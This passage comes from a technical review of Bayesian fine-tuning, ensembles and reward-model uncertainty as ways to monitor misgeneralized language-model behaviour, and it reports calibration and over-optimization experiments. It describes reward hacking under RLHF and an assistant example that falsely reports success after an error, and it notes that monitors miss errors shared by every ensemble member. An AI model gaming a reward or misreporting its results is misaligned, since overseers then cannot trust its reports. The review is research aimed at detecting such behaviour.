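Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the two proposals for cautious AI discussed at the outset, is the strongest advocate of keeping many hypotheses for safety reasons. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, he writes that people can't risk a superintelligent AI making confidently wrong predictions of harm. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described training a predictor on an objective whose global minimum is the Bayesian predictor. A predictor that reached this minimum would not need a separate ensemble, but training may stop short of it.

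Sceptics reply that a modest ensemble already provides most of the benefit. They argue that training a network from a random start is much like drawing one sample from the posterior, so a full posterior adds only the hypotheses too improbable to appear among a few samples. If a rule has a posterior probability of 0.2, five independent samples include it 67% of the time. If the probability is 0.01, five samples include it 5% of the time, and raising that to 95% takes about 300 samples.

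Finding such a rare rule may not help much. Two random samples would disagree because of it only 2% of the time, so the monitor would have to raise an alarm even when very few samples dissent. It would then also respond to other improbable rules, such as "predict harm whenever a person would not understand the situation", and might never stop raising alarms.

Defenders of Bayesian methods answer that improbable hypotheses matter when the possible harm is catastrophic. With a full posterior, an operator could choose how probable a harmful hypothesis must be before it counts, and lower that threshold for riskier actions. Five adapters with equally weighted votes can't express a probability between zero and 20%. A good Bayesian approximation might also need less computation than hundreds of adapters, and it might be easier to prove safety bounds for it or to inspect and change its prior. Sceptics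 agree that interpretable hypotheses would be valuable, but argue that an ensemble of interpretable models would provide them just as well.

It is doubtful that training amounts to posterior sampling for the weights that matter here. As the corner pixels show, when the data don't constrain a weight, its posterior is the same as its prior, but training with weight decay pulls it to a single value. Three hundred adapters could therefore all lack a rule that has a probability of 0.2 under the posterior. This supports the defenders' view that training and posterior sampling differ, though in the image experiments the difference made the averaged answers worse.

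Current fine-tuning methods don't provide a full posterior, so a developer chooses between a few independent training runs and many variations on one run. Independent runs are more likely to learn different rules. Variations on one run take less compute to produce, and their predictions can differ widely where the training data don't determine the answer.

Some sceptics suggest applying Bayesian methods only to a small classifier that reads a frozen language model's internal representations. An accurate posterior is feasible for a classifier of that size. For the to-do list assistant, the classifier could estimate whether a reply matches what the function returned. Classifiers sampled from the posterior could disagree on the first failed call, but only if the frozen model represents failed and successful calls differently.

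## Benchmark experiments on predicting errors under distribution shift

Most experiments on Bayesian fine-tuning use a multiple-choice test that Yang and colleagues introduced with Laplace-LoRA. Researchers fine-tune a model to answer with a single letter, using OpenBookQA, a set of about 5,000 elementary science questions with four possible answers each. They test it on held-out questions from the same set, then on school science questions from ARC, which count as a small shift, and on MMLU subjects such as law and engineering, which count as a large one.

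Accuracy falls as the questions move away from elementary science, and with a good method, confidence should fall at the same rate. ECE and NLL measure this across a whole test set, but they don't directly show whether confidence was lower on the questions the model got wrong.

### The standard test on Llama 2

Lin and colleagues ran this test on Llama 2 7B. The table gives ECE in percentage points.

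| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 9.8 | 22.2 | 15.8 | 34.2 | 38.4 | 35.2 | 34.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 9.4 | 6.3 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| Checkpoint ensemble | 4.7 | 17.7 | 12.1 | 29.1 | 32.5 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 14.5 | 12.8 | 23.9 | 17.6 |
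| BLoB | 3.8 | 9.6 | 5.5 | 12.6 | 22.3 | 25.3 | 16.4 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.7 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 20.4 | 16.5 | 12.9 |

Accuracy and NLL from the same experiment are below, with the four MMLU subjects averaged.

| Method | Accuracy, OpenBookQA | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, MMLU | NLL, OpenBookQA | NLL, ARC-Challenge | NLL, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 77.7% | 67.9% | 42.2% | 0.71 | 1.30 | 2.08 |
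| Temperature scaling | 77.7% | 68.0% | 43.3% | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.41 |
| Checkpoint ensemble | 78.2% | 67.9% | 41.4% | 0.65 | 1.03 | 1.74 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 78.1% | 69.2% | 42.7% | 0.62 | 0.85 | 1.39 |
| BLoB | 81.5% | 67.7% | 42.9% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.79 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 81.6% | 69.5% | 43.1% | 0.49 | 0.82 | 1.28 |

Bayesian-LoRA, the method Lin and colleagues propose, has a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than Laplace-LoRA on computer science, law and health. Laplace-LoRA has the lower ECE on engineering (12.8 against 20.4) and on all three sets of science questions. Lin and colleagues conclude that corrections made after training work well for small shifts but become outdated under large ones, while training with noise builds the uncertainty into the weights.

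The engineering results are too noisy to support much. Temperature scaling can't change which answer the model ranks first, yet its engineering accuracy is 44.4%, against 41.2% for ordinary LoRA. The two figures must therefore come from different adapters, so a gap of three points can arise without any difference in method.

The large shifts are also very hard for this model. Giving each of four answers 25% produces an NLL of ln 4, or 1.39. Laplace-LoRA matches but doesn't beat that score on the MMLU subjects, and no method in the tables beats it on law. The better methods help here mainly by stopping the model from being confident about questions it mostly can't answer.

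Lin and colleagues also reduced their method to a point estimate by fixing its noise close to zero and removing the normalizing flow. On OpenBookQA, this version behaved like ordinary LoRA, with 77.8% accuracy and an ECE of 9.8 points. Restoring the noise without the flow lowered ECE to 5.8 points, almost the same as the full method's 5.7, so the noise accounts for nearly all of the improvement in calibration.

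The Bayesian-LoRA tests on written text all use in-distribution data. On competition maths problems, Bayesian-LoRA reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 14-billion-parameter model's written reasoning from 12.2 to 5.8 points, while Laplace reduced it to 7.1 and temperature scaling to 10.7. On Wikipedia text, Bayesian-LoRA lowered negative log-likelihood (NLL) from 1.75 to 1.66 over all tokens, but only from 5.16 to 5.12 on the 5% of tokens where the ordinary model's uncertainty was highest.

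### Temperature scaling under the same shift

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* repeats the OpenBookQA-to-MMLU test with newer Qwen3 models and a corrected version of MMLU. It runs every method in one codebase, with four random seeds. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, averaged over biology, computer science, chemistry, maths and physics. They aren't comparable with the Llama 2 figures, because Qwen3-8B is a stronger model and answers many more of the questions correctly.

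| Method | ECE, OpenBookQA | ECE, MMLU | NLL, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 5.6 | 21.8 | 1.24 | 67.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 3.3 | 12.6 | 0.77 | 67.6% |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 5.7 | 19.2 | 1.08 | 68.2% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 7.1 | 11.4 | 0.81 | 66.9% |
| BLoB | 3.3 | 14.9 | 0.89 | 68.3% |
| ScalaBL | 2.6 | 14.1 | 0.80 | 68.6% |
| TFB | 4.1 | 16.8 | 0.99 | 67.7% |

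Temperature scaling fits a single number on 500 held-out OpenBookQA questions. With that same number, it gave the lowest NLL in the table on MMLU and a lower ECE than every method except Laplace-LoRA. It also had a lower average ECE than BLoB at four of the five model sizes tested, which ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a fixed correction stops working under a large shift.

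The ensemble result is also discouraging, because independent training runs were the most promising way to get adapters that had learned different rules, yet averaging ten of them reduced ECE on MMLU by less than three points. On physics, the ensemble was right 57.5% of the time but had an ECE of 28.2 points. The gain was larger at 14 billion parameters, where ECE fell from 20.8 to 12.8 points.

Laplace-LoRA had a low ECE on MMLU but a high one on ARC-Easy. When trained and tested on ARC-Easy, its version of Qwen3-8B was 96.3% accurate but had an ECE of 35.1 points, almost all from underconfidence. The ECE grew from 5.0 points in the smallest model to 40.8 in the largest. This may be because larger models fit their training answers more confidently, which widens Laplace's noise.

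Accuracy nearly always falls on unfamiliar questions, so a method that lowers confidence everywhere will look better on expected calibration error (ECE) under shift, even if it doesn't respond to unfamiliarity. A monitor needs confidence to fall more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

### How much fine-tuning changes

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* argues that the usual datasets are poor tests because fine-tuning hardly improves the model's answers on them. The next table compares the paper's 8-billion-parameter models before and after ordinary LoRA training. Each run trains on 20,000 examples, in 5,000 steps of four, so the number of passes over a dataset depends on its size.

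| Dataset | Task | Passes through the data | Accuracy before → after | NLL before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 18 | 91.2% → 91.8% | 0.95 → 0.83 |
| WinoGrande (small) | Fill in a blank using common sense | 31 | 51.1% → 76.0% | 1.66 → 2.61 |
| SLAKE | Yes-or-no questions about medical scans | 12 | 78.9% → 89.2% | 0.78 → 0.98 |
| MathVerse | Maths problems with diagrams | 14 | 50.2% → 51.3% | 1.75 → 4.76 |
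| Circuit Logic | Find the output of a logic circuit | 2 | 38.7% → 84.2% | 2.01 → 0.29 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA | Match a graph to its formula | 2 | 67.3% → 96.6% | 1.92 → 0.09 |

Before fine-tuning, the model could already answer nearly all the ARC-Challenge questions it would get right afterwards. The benchmark's researchers found the same on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. They describe Bayesian adaptation on such data as a resource-intensive way to calibrate a model on familiar questions. The lack of room for improvement is an even bigger limitation for a developer worried about trained-in behaviour, because a model that learned almost nothing from fine-tuning has almost no new behaviour that could fail to generalize.

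MathVerse has the opposite problem. Fine-tuning barely changed accuracy there either, but it nearly tripled NLL, so its main effect was to make the model more confident in its wrong answers. Circuit Logic and SymbolicRegressionQA are the most useful of the six for studying generalization, because training gave the model a skill it clearly lacked before.

### Does training on each example once remove the need?

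One objection to Bayesian fine-tuning is that it may be unnecessary when training uses each example only once. Every step then measures the loss on data the model hasn't seen, so the model can't lower that loss by memorizing answers. The best way to lower NLL on fresh data is to predict the true probabilities. With enough data and a flexible enough model, ordinary training should therefore produce good calibration without a posterior.

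WinoGrande is well suited to checking this because its training sets come in several sizes, each containing the smaller ones, with one shared test set. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* gives these ECE results for Qwen3-8B:

| | 160 examples | 640 examples | 2,558 examples | 10,234 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 125 | 31 | 8 | 2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 26.4 | 22.7 | 17.0 | 5.3 |
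| Temperature scaling | 13.2 | 12.6 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 25.2 | 19.8 | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 17.7 | 18.9 | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| BLoB | 12.6 | 10.8 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| ScalaBL | 15.2 | 12.5 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| TFB | 23.1 | 19.9 | 14.0 | 4.1 |

The gap between the best and worst methods is almost 14 points with 160 examples and 3.5 points with 10,234. The benchmark's researchers conclude that Bayesian adaptation helps most when training data are scarce. But they kept the number of training steps fixed, so examples in the larger sets were repeated much less. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the ordinary adapter improved because it saw more examples or because it saw each one fewer times. Either way, the results support the objection for questions of the same kind as the training data.

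Temperature scaling has an advantage in this comparison because it could use 30,164 held-out questions, 188 times as many as the smallest training set. A developer with little data wouldn't have such a large held-out set, and one who did have that many labelled questions would do better to train on most of them.

The objection doesn't apply to shifted inputs. Training on fresh examples moves the model towards the true probabilities only on the distribution those examples come from, so one pass through a million successful function calls would still support the to-do list assistant's two rules equally.

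### Circuits and formulas

Circuit Logic makes it possible to check this. Each task is to decide whether a logic circuit's output is true or false for given input values, with the circuit shown either as a diagram drawn in text characters or as an equivalent formula. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* trains on 10,000 examples in one form and tests on 1,000 in the other. After only two passes through the data, ordinary LoRA is well calibrated on the form it was trained on.

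The next table shows the results of training on formulas and testing on diagrams. The ECE columns give the result on formulas first, then on diagrams.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: accuracy on diagrams | Qwen3-4B: ECE | Qwen3-8B: accuracy on diagrams | Qwen3-8B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 61.3% | 2.5 → 26.6 | 64.5% | 2.3 → 10.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 61.3% | 2.4 → 29.3 | 64.5% | 2.0 → 11.1 |
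| Ensemble of ten adapters | 61.3% | 2.6 → 24.9 | 65.2% | 2.1 → 9.8 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 61.3% | 5.4 → 23.8 | 64.1% | 5.3 → 9.2 |
| BLoB | 62.5% | 2.3 → 21.4 | 74.0% | 3.0 → 14.5 |
| ScalaBL | 61.4% | 3.5 → 22.2 | 70.5% | 4.6 → 15.6 |
| TFB | 63.5% | 8.6 → 6.4 | 58.9% | 7.0 → 3.6 |

Good calibration on formulas did not carry over to diagrams. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the ordinary adapters scored 61.3% on diagrams with every seed. The most likely explanation is that every adapter gave every diagram the same answer, which was right 61.3% of the time. The adapters had learned to evaluate formulas with 84% accuracy, yet independent training runs all failed on diagrams in the same way. Of the multiple-choice results, this one is closest to the example of the five to-do list adapters that all report success.

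The Bayesian methods provided little protection. A model that always put 50% on each answer would have an NLL of 0.69 on this task. The ordinary 4-billion-parameter adapter scored 0.77, the ensemble 0.71, Laplace-LoRA 0.70, BLoB 0.68 and ScalaBL 0.67. Temperature scaling made the ordinary adapter worse, at 0.85. The temperature fitted on formulas must have made the model more confident, which hurt it on diagrams though not on formulas. Lin and colleagues' warning about stale corrections held here, although it didn't for MMLU.

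TFB is the exception on expected calibration error (ECE), but it had the highest ECE on formulas at both model sizes. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was also the least accurate method on diagrams. These results are consistent with TFB's use of a single noise level, which reduces confidence on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike.

BLoB's accuracy and NLL in the larger model are more encouraging than its ECE. It got 74.0% of the diagrams right, nearly 10 points more than the ordinary adapter, and had a lower NLL (0.58 against 0.62). So noise during training may sometimes help a skill to generalize, as well as affecting the model's confidence. The effect isn't reliable, though. When training used diagrams and testing used formulas, BLoB was 14 points more accurate than the ordinary adapter in the 4-billion-parameter model, but 12 points less accurate in the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

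### From calibration to detecting errors

All the results so far concern calibration or accuracy, but a monitor has to pick out individual errors. A temperature-scaled adapter can still be used for this because it gives each input its own confidence, even though the temperature is a single number fitted to a whole dataset. The differences in confidence between inputs come from the original adapter, and scaling only changes their size.

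With two possible answers, temperature scaling never changes the order of inputs by confidence, so reviewers who check the least certain 1% of replies will see the same replies before and after scaling. With more answers, the order can change slightly. For example, a model is 88% confident in its top answer if that answer's logit is 2 higher than that of the only other plausible answer. It is 95% confident if the top logit is 4 higher than those of three other plausible answers. At a temperature of 2, these confidences become 73% and 71%, so the second question is now the less certain one. Such changes are not guaranteed to put more errors among the least certain replies.

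For the image experiment in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter vision model on SLAKE and added increasing amounts of random noise to the test scans. Accuracy fell for every method. At the highest noise level, the average entropy of wrong answers stayed low for ordinary LoRA and was much higher for BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA. This doesn't show that those four methods are better at detecting errors, because temperature scaling was competitive with them, and on yes-or-no questions it can't have improved how the scans were ranked by uncertainty. It raised the entropy of right and wrong answers together. High entropy on errors is only useful if the entropy on correct answers is lower, so a test of error detection would have to compare the two.

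Lin and colleagues argue that better calibration improves decisions such as when to skip a question or pass it to a larger model. This is true when the decision uses a fixed confidence threshold, such as "ask a person whenever confidence is below 80%", but less clear when the aim is to find the worst replies. On the small WinoGrande set, their method had by far the best ECE, at 4.9 points against 12.8 for temperature scaling. But its NLL was 0.79, worse than the 0.68 for temperature scaling and the 0.69 that answering 50% every time would have given. An NLL that high at 70.9% accuracy means that the model made some mistakes with extreme confidence, and a monitor based on confidence would miss those.

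The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better, and it reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. On the five MMLU subjects, temperature scaling improved the average score of the ordinary Qwen3-8B adapter from 0.50 to 0.42. ScalaBL scored 0.41, Laplace-LoRA 0.43, BLoB 0.44 and the ensemble 0.47. The Bayesian methods did not score clearly better than the single rescaled adapter, which is some indirect evidence that sampling weights did not make errors much easier to identify.

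### Choosing what to label next

One experiment in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* uses disagreement directly. In active learning, the model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. The researchers started with ten labelled questions from SymbolicRegressionQA. In each round they:

1. trained a new adapter from scratch for 1,000 steps on the examples labelled so far;
2. scored 1,000 randomly chosen unlabelled questions;
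3. added the ten highest-scoring questions, with their answers, to the training set.

For the Bayesian methods, the score was epistemic uncertainty. Methods that make only one prediction used its entropy instead.

Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA had a better NLL than the single-prediction methods. ScalaBL did especially well, followed by TFB and the ensembles, while BLoB was about as good as Monte Carlo dropout. The researchers suspect that Laplace-LoRA did worse because there were too few examples to estimate the curvature well.

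This is the benchmark's best result for Bayesian fine-tuning, and it matches one use proposed in the safety case, which is finding the inputs where new training examples would help most. It is less certain how much of the gain came from choosing better questions, because the methods also differ in how they train. The researchers suggest that ScalaBL's small set of random numbers helps it avoid overfitting when data are scarce. Training the same methods on randomly chosen questions would separate the two effects. All the questions also came from one source, so the result doesn't show that disagreement would pick out any failed function calls in a large pool of successful ones.

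### How little randomness good calibration needs

ScalaBL performs about as well as BLoB on most of these tests, using eight random numbers per layer instead of tens of thousands. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* also reports strong calibration from just switching an adapter's components on and off at random. At rank 8, this method allows only 256 versions of each layer's adapter.

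Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, freeze both of the adapter's outer matrices and train only a small square matrix between them, which has 64 entries at rank 8. They estimate a posterior over those entries with either the Laplace approximation or SWAG. Calibration improved, and a covariance matrix of rank 2 was often enough to describe how the entries vary together.

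These savings are useful, but they also show that calibration tests are easy to pass. A few random numbers can lower a model's confidence even if every sampled model follows the same rule. Researchers who choose methods by expected calibration error (ECE) may therefore end up with posteriors too small to include the alternative behaviour that a monitor needs to detect.

For a monitor, the choice of frozen matrices in Dubovik and colleagues' method could matter more than the size of the posterior. One option picks directions that preserve each layer's output on the fine-tuning data. If that data contains only successful calls, a direction that responds only to errors could be dropped before training begins, and no posterior sample could then vary along it. The other options use the main directions of the pretrained weights, a fixed set of waves or random directions. These don't depend on the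 fine-tuning data, so they don't discard a direction merely because it is inactive in that data.

### Time and memory

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* measured speed and memory use on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Most sampling methods need no more memory at test time than ordinary LoRA because they run their ten samples one after another, but this also makes them much slower. None is significantly faster than the rest. Laplace-LoRA needs far more memory than the others, and the gap grows with model size. Training takes little compute by comparison, with a typical run lasting 5 to 20 minutes on one GPU.

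Lin and colleagues measured time relative to ordinary LoRA, with four samples for the sampling methods and three members for each ensemble:

| Method | Training time | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian-LoRA | 1.2× | 2.8× |
| BLoB | 1.1× | 6.3× |
| Laplace-LoRA | 1.1× | 4.4× |
| Laplace on the last layer only | 1.1× | 1.9× |
| Checkpoint ensemble | 1× | 3× |
| Ensemble of separate adapters | 3× | 3× |

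Using two samples reduced Bayesian-LoRA's time per answer to 1.5 times that of ordinary LoRA. Two samples may be enough to improve an average, but they are a weak basis for a warning. If one in five sampled adapters would report a failed call honestly, two samples would include such an adapter only 36% of the time. The timings are also for single-letter answers. Full replies would take longer, so a developer might sample only in conversations that involve an unusual tool result or an action that is hard to undo.

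Temperature scaling adds almost no time per answer, so *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* recommends it to anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier and can collect a validation set. The researchers think Bayesian methods are more promising when the pretrained model knows little about the task and fine-tuning data are limited.

### Missing knowledge and misgeneralized behaviour

When a model fine-tuned on elementary science gets a law question wrong, it is usually because the model lacks the legal knowledge, which the training set could not have taught it. The to-do list assistant, by contrast, has the error message in its context, and the pretrained model could probably interpret it correctly. The assistant's reply is wrong because of the rule it learned about what to tell the user.

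The two kinds of error can produce different signs. When a model hasn't learned the answer to a multiple-choice question, it often spreads its probability over several letters, which can be seen with a single set of weights. Fine-tuning tends to hide this uncertainty by making the model overconfident, and temperature scaling and Bayesian training can each restore some of it. A method can therefore do well on MMLU by preserving the pretrained model's uncertainty, even if all its sampled weights follow the same rule. An assistant that has learned to report success every time may have no such uncertainty to restore.

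Multiple-choice questions could still test trained-in behaviour if researchers built the ambiguity into the training data. Suppose they fine-tune a model on questions it can already answer, and the user suggests the correct answer in every example. The rules "give the right answer" and "agree with the user" would then fit the training data equally well. At test time, the user suggests wrong answers to questions of the same difficulty. Since the model can answer such questions, its errors would come mainly from having learned to agree with the user.

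The researchers could then use AUROC and recall at a 1% false-alarm rate to measure how well epistemic uncertainty separates replies that give in to the user from those that don't, with the entropy of a single adapter as the baseline. They should also include correct suggestions in a new format, such as another language, to check that uncertainty doesn't rise just because the input is unfamiliar. A Bayesian method that passed would have detected a misgeneralized rule, which MMLU results can't establish.

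## Experiments on reward models trained from human preferences

A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to score responses by how much people would prefer them. Developers use this learned value judgement to select another model's responses or to train that model. Both uses lead to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, so reward models provide a direct test of whether uncertainty rises when a learned judgement stops generalizing.

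The training data are comparisons in which someone read two responses to the same prompt and chose one. The model gives response y to prompt x a score r(x, y), and its predicted probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If one response scores 1 point higher than another, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises this to 95%. Training raises the predicted probability of the choices people made. Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, a chat model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), further training changes the chat model so that its responses score higher, usually with a penalty on its KL divergence from the original.

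### Why optimization favours errors

Picking the highest-scoring of n responses favours those that the reward model overrates. Suppose the score is true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. For the highest-scoring of 12,500 responses, quality and error are then both about 2.75 above average, so quality has improved even though the score is inflated. Quality falls as n grows only if the highest scores come increasingly from error, which can happen when the highest-scoring responses are of a kind that the training comparisons hardly covered.

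RLHF can amplify reward errors much more. With a KL penalty of strength λ, ideal training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(r/λ), where r is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Overestimating a response's reward by 1 point therefore multiplies its relative probability by 2.7 when λ is 1, and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation to show that the loss of true reward grows exponentially with the error and with 1/λ.

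Reward over-optimization occurs when a reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They asked an over-optimized chat model for an example of a company that gives back to the community. It named no company and soon began repeating phrases about ensuring compliance, integrity and quality. The reward model that had guided its training scored this reply 7.1, while a much larger reward model scored it −0.9.

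### Choosing responses with an uncertainty penalty

If the reward model were uncertain about such replies, a developer could lower their scores. One rule ranks responses by their mean score minus k times the standard deviation, and another subtracts a multiple of the variance instead. A third uses the lowest score that any ensemble member gives. Suppose five reward models score two replies to the user whose to-do list function returned an error:

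| | Honest report of the error | False claim of success |
|---|---|---|
| Five scores | 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 0.6 | 2, 2, 2, 2, −2 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Lowest score | 0.6 | −2 |

The mean alone selects the false claim. Any k above 1/7 reverses the choice, as does the lowest-score rule. But if the fifth model also gave the false claim 2 points, the standard deviation would be zero and every rule would select it.

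Before combining scores, the developer has to put them on the same scale. Training only compares responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores for that prompt doesn't change its predictions. If one member's scores are all 10 points lower than the others', taking the lowest score always discards the other four. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

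Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the main rules from one formula. They replace the score with

−β ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where the average is over the ensemble or posterior. A large β gives the mean and a β near zero gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Other distributions can make this variance rule too harsh. At β = 0.25, it gives the false claim −3.92, below even the harshest member's −2, while the exact formula gives −1.60. Five members also provide a poor estimate of the variance, with a typical relative error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate. They add that the penalty helps only if the variance tracks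 true epistemic uncertainty, which the formula can't guarantee.

### Early gains from ensembles and Laplace

Most of these experiments use a larger "gold" reward model in place of people, because collecting human judgements of millions of responses would be too expensive. The gold model labels the comparisons used to train a smaller model, the proxy, and later scores the responses that the proxy selects.

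Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five proxies, mostly with 44 million parameters each. The proxies differed in the order of their training data and the initial values of their scoring layer. In one version, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the ensemble mean still led to over-optimization, but the lowest-score and variance rules did not.

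Under RLHF, those two rules reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. Preventing it with a single proxy reward model required a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance.

Coste and colleagues also measured how much the proxies disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance between proxies grew about 2.5-fold when the chat model optimized their mean, but only about 20% when it optimized the mean minus a multiple of the variance. So disagreement rose as optimization moved responses away from the training data, and the variance penalty kept the chat model closer to responses on which the proxies agreed.

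Yang and colleagues tested whether a single adapter could provide the same benefit. They fine-tuned a proxy reward model with 70 million parameters using LoRA and applied the Laplace approximation to the adapter. A chat model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters judged the responses that the proxy selected. Without a penalty, the gold score eventually fell as the proxy chose from more responses (larger n). Penalizing the Laplace uncertainty improved the gold score considerably. The penalty lowered proxy scores most at large n, where over-optimization was worst. Standard deviation and variance penalties worked about equally well. Yang and colleagues also report a benefit under RLHF.

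This is a cleaner test of uncertainty than an ensemble. Averaging several proxies can improve the choice even without using their disagreement, but the Laplace mean is the original proxy's score, so any improvement over that proxy must come from the penalty.

Combining Laplace with an ensemble improved the gold score further, but the formula Yang and colleagues used leaves out disagreement between the proxies. It treats their scores as independent and calculates the uncertainty of their average. If each of the five proxies in the table had a Laplace variance of 0.5, this formula would give the false claim a variance of 5 × 0.5/25 = 0.1. Including the disagreement between proxies would give 0.5 + 2.56 = 3.06. The combined method's uncertainty estimate could therefore fail to reflect the fifth proxy's low score at all.

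### Differences in pretraining and fine-tuning

Reward models that start from the same pretrained model may share its errors. To measure this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of a T5 language model, changing only the random seed, which affected the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, making 25 reward models for each task and each model size, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

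All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when they picked the best of 64 summaries, two models that shared a pretraining seed chose the same one 43% of the time, compared with only 26% for two models with different pretraining seeds.

The same experiment shows how much overestimation each kind of disagreement can reveal. By its own scores, a reward model's chosen summary was 2.21 points better than a random one. The improvement was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining seed but different fine-tuning seeds, and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining seeds. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore revealed less than half as much overestimation as changing the pretraining seed. This is a problem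 for Bayesian fine-tuning in general, because the sampled adapters normally share one pretrained model.

Varying the pretraining also helped in selecting summaries. A larger reward model judged whether the summary selected from 64 candidates beat one from the original chat model. With the largest proxies, the win rate was 85.3% for a single proxy, 87.3% for the mean score of five that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90.0% for the mean score of five with different pretraining. Penalizing disagreement among the five with different pretraining was slightly worse than ignoring it. Subtracting the standard deviation gave 89.5%, and taking the lowest score gave 88.3%.

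RLHF with the smallest proxies was a harder test. The next table shows the larger model's average score for the resulting summaries. A smaller λ means a weaker KL penalty and therefore stronger optimization.

| Reward used in training | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single proxy | −0.78 | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Different fine-tuning seeds, mean | −0.79 | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
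| Different fine-tuning seeds, mean minus standard deviation | −0.78 | −0.36 | −0.39 | −1.19 |
| Different pretraining seeds, mean | −0.78 | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| Different pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | −0.77 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.96 |

Every version got worse between λ = 0.03 and λ = 0.01. The penalty helped the ensemble with different pretraining except when optimization was strongest, where using the penalty did worse than taking the plain mean. At that point, the penalty also had a smaller effect than changing the pretraining seed.

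With the largest proxies, the scores kept rising even at λ = 0.01. This may not mean that scale solves the problem, because the larger model that judged the summaries was trained on the same preference data as the proxies and may have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more over-optimization when they used a separate language model as the judge.

### Errors that every member shared

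Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the responses that ensembles had failed to prevent, and found five:

- Chat responses turned into lists. About 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, but after RLHF the share was roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied longer passages from the original post.
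- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- They also left out numbers, which made them less specific.

The lists are the closest match to the failed function call. They were about equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the data gave little reason to favour or avoid them. The reward models still learned to score responses with lists higher, much as five to-do list adapters could all learn to report success. The α-Rényi objective might not help, because it needs conflicting examples to separate the adapters.

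The researchers illustrated these failures with the ensemble mean, which never penalizes disagreement. A penalty might have slowed the move to lists, since some members rewarded lists more than others. It could do much less about summary length, because all the members rewarded the same change. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

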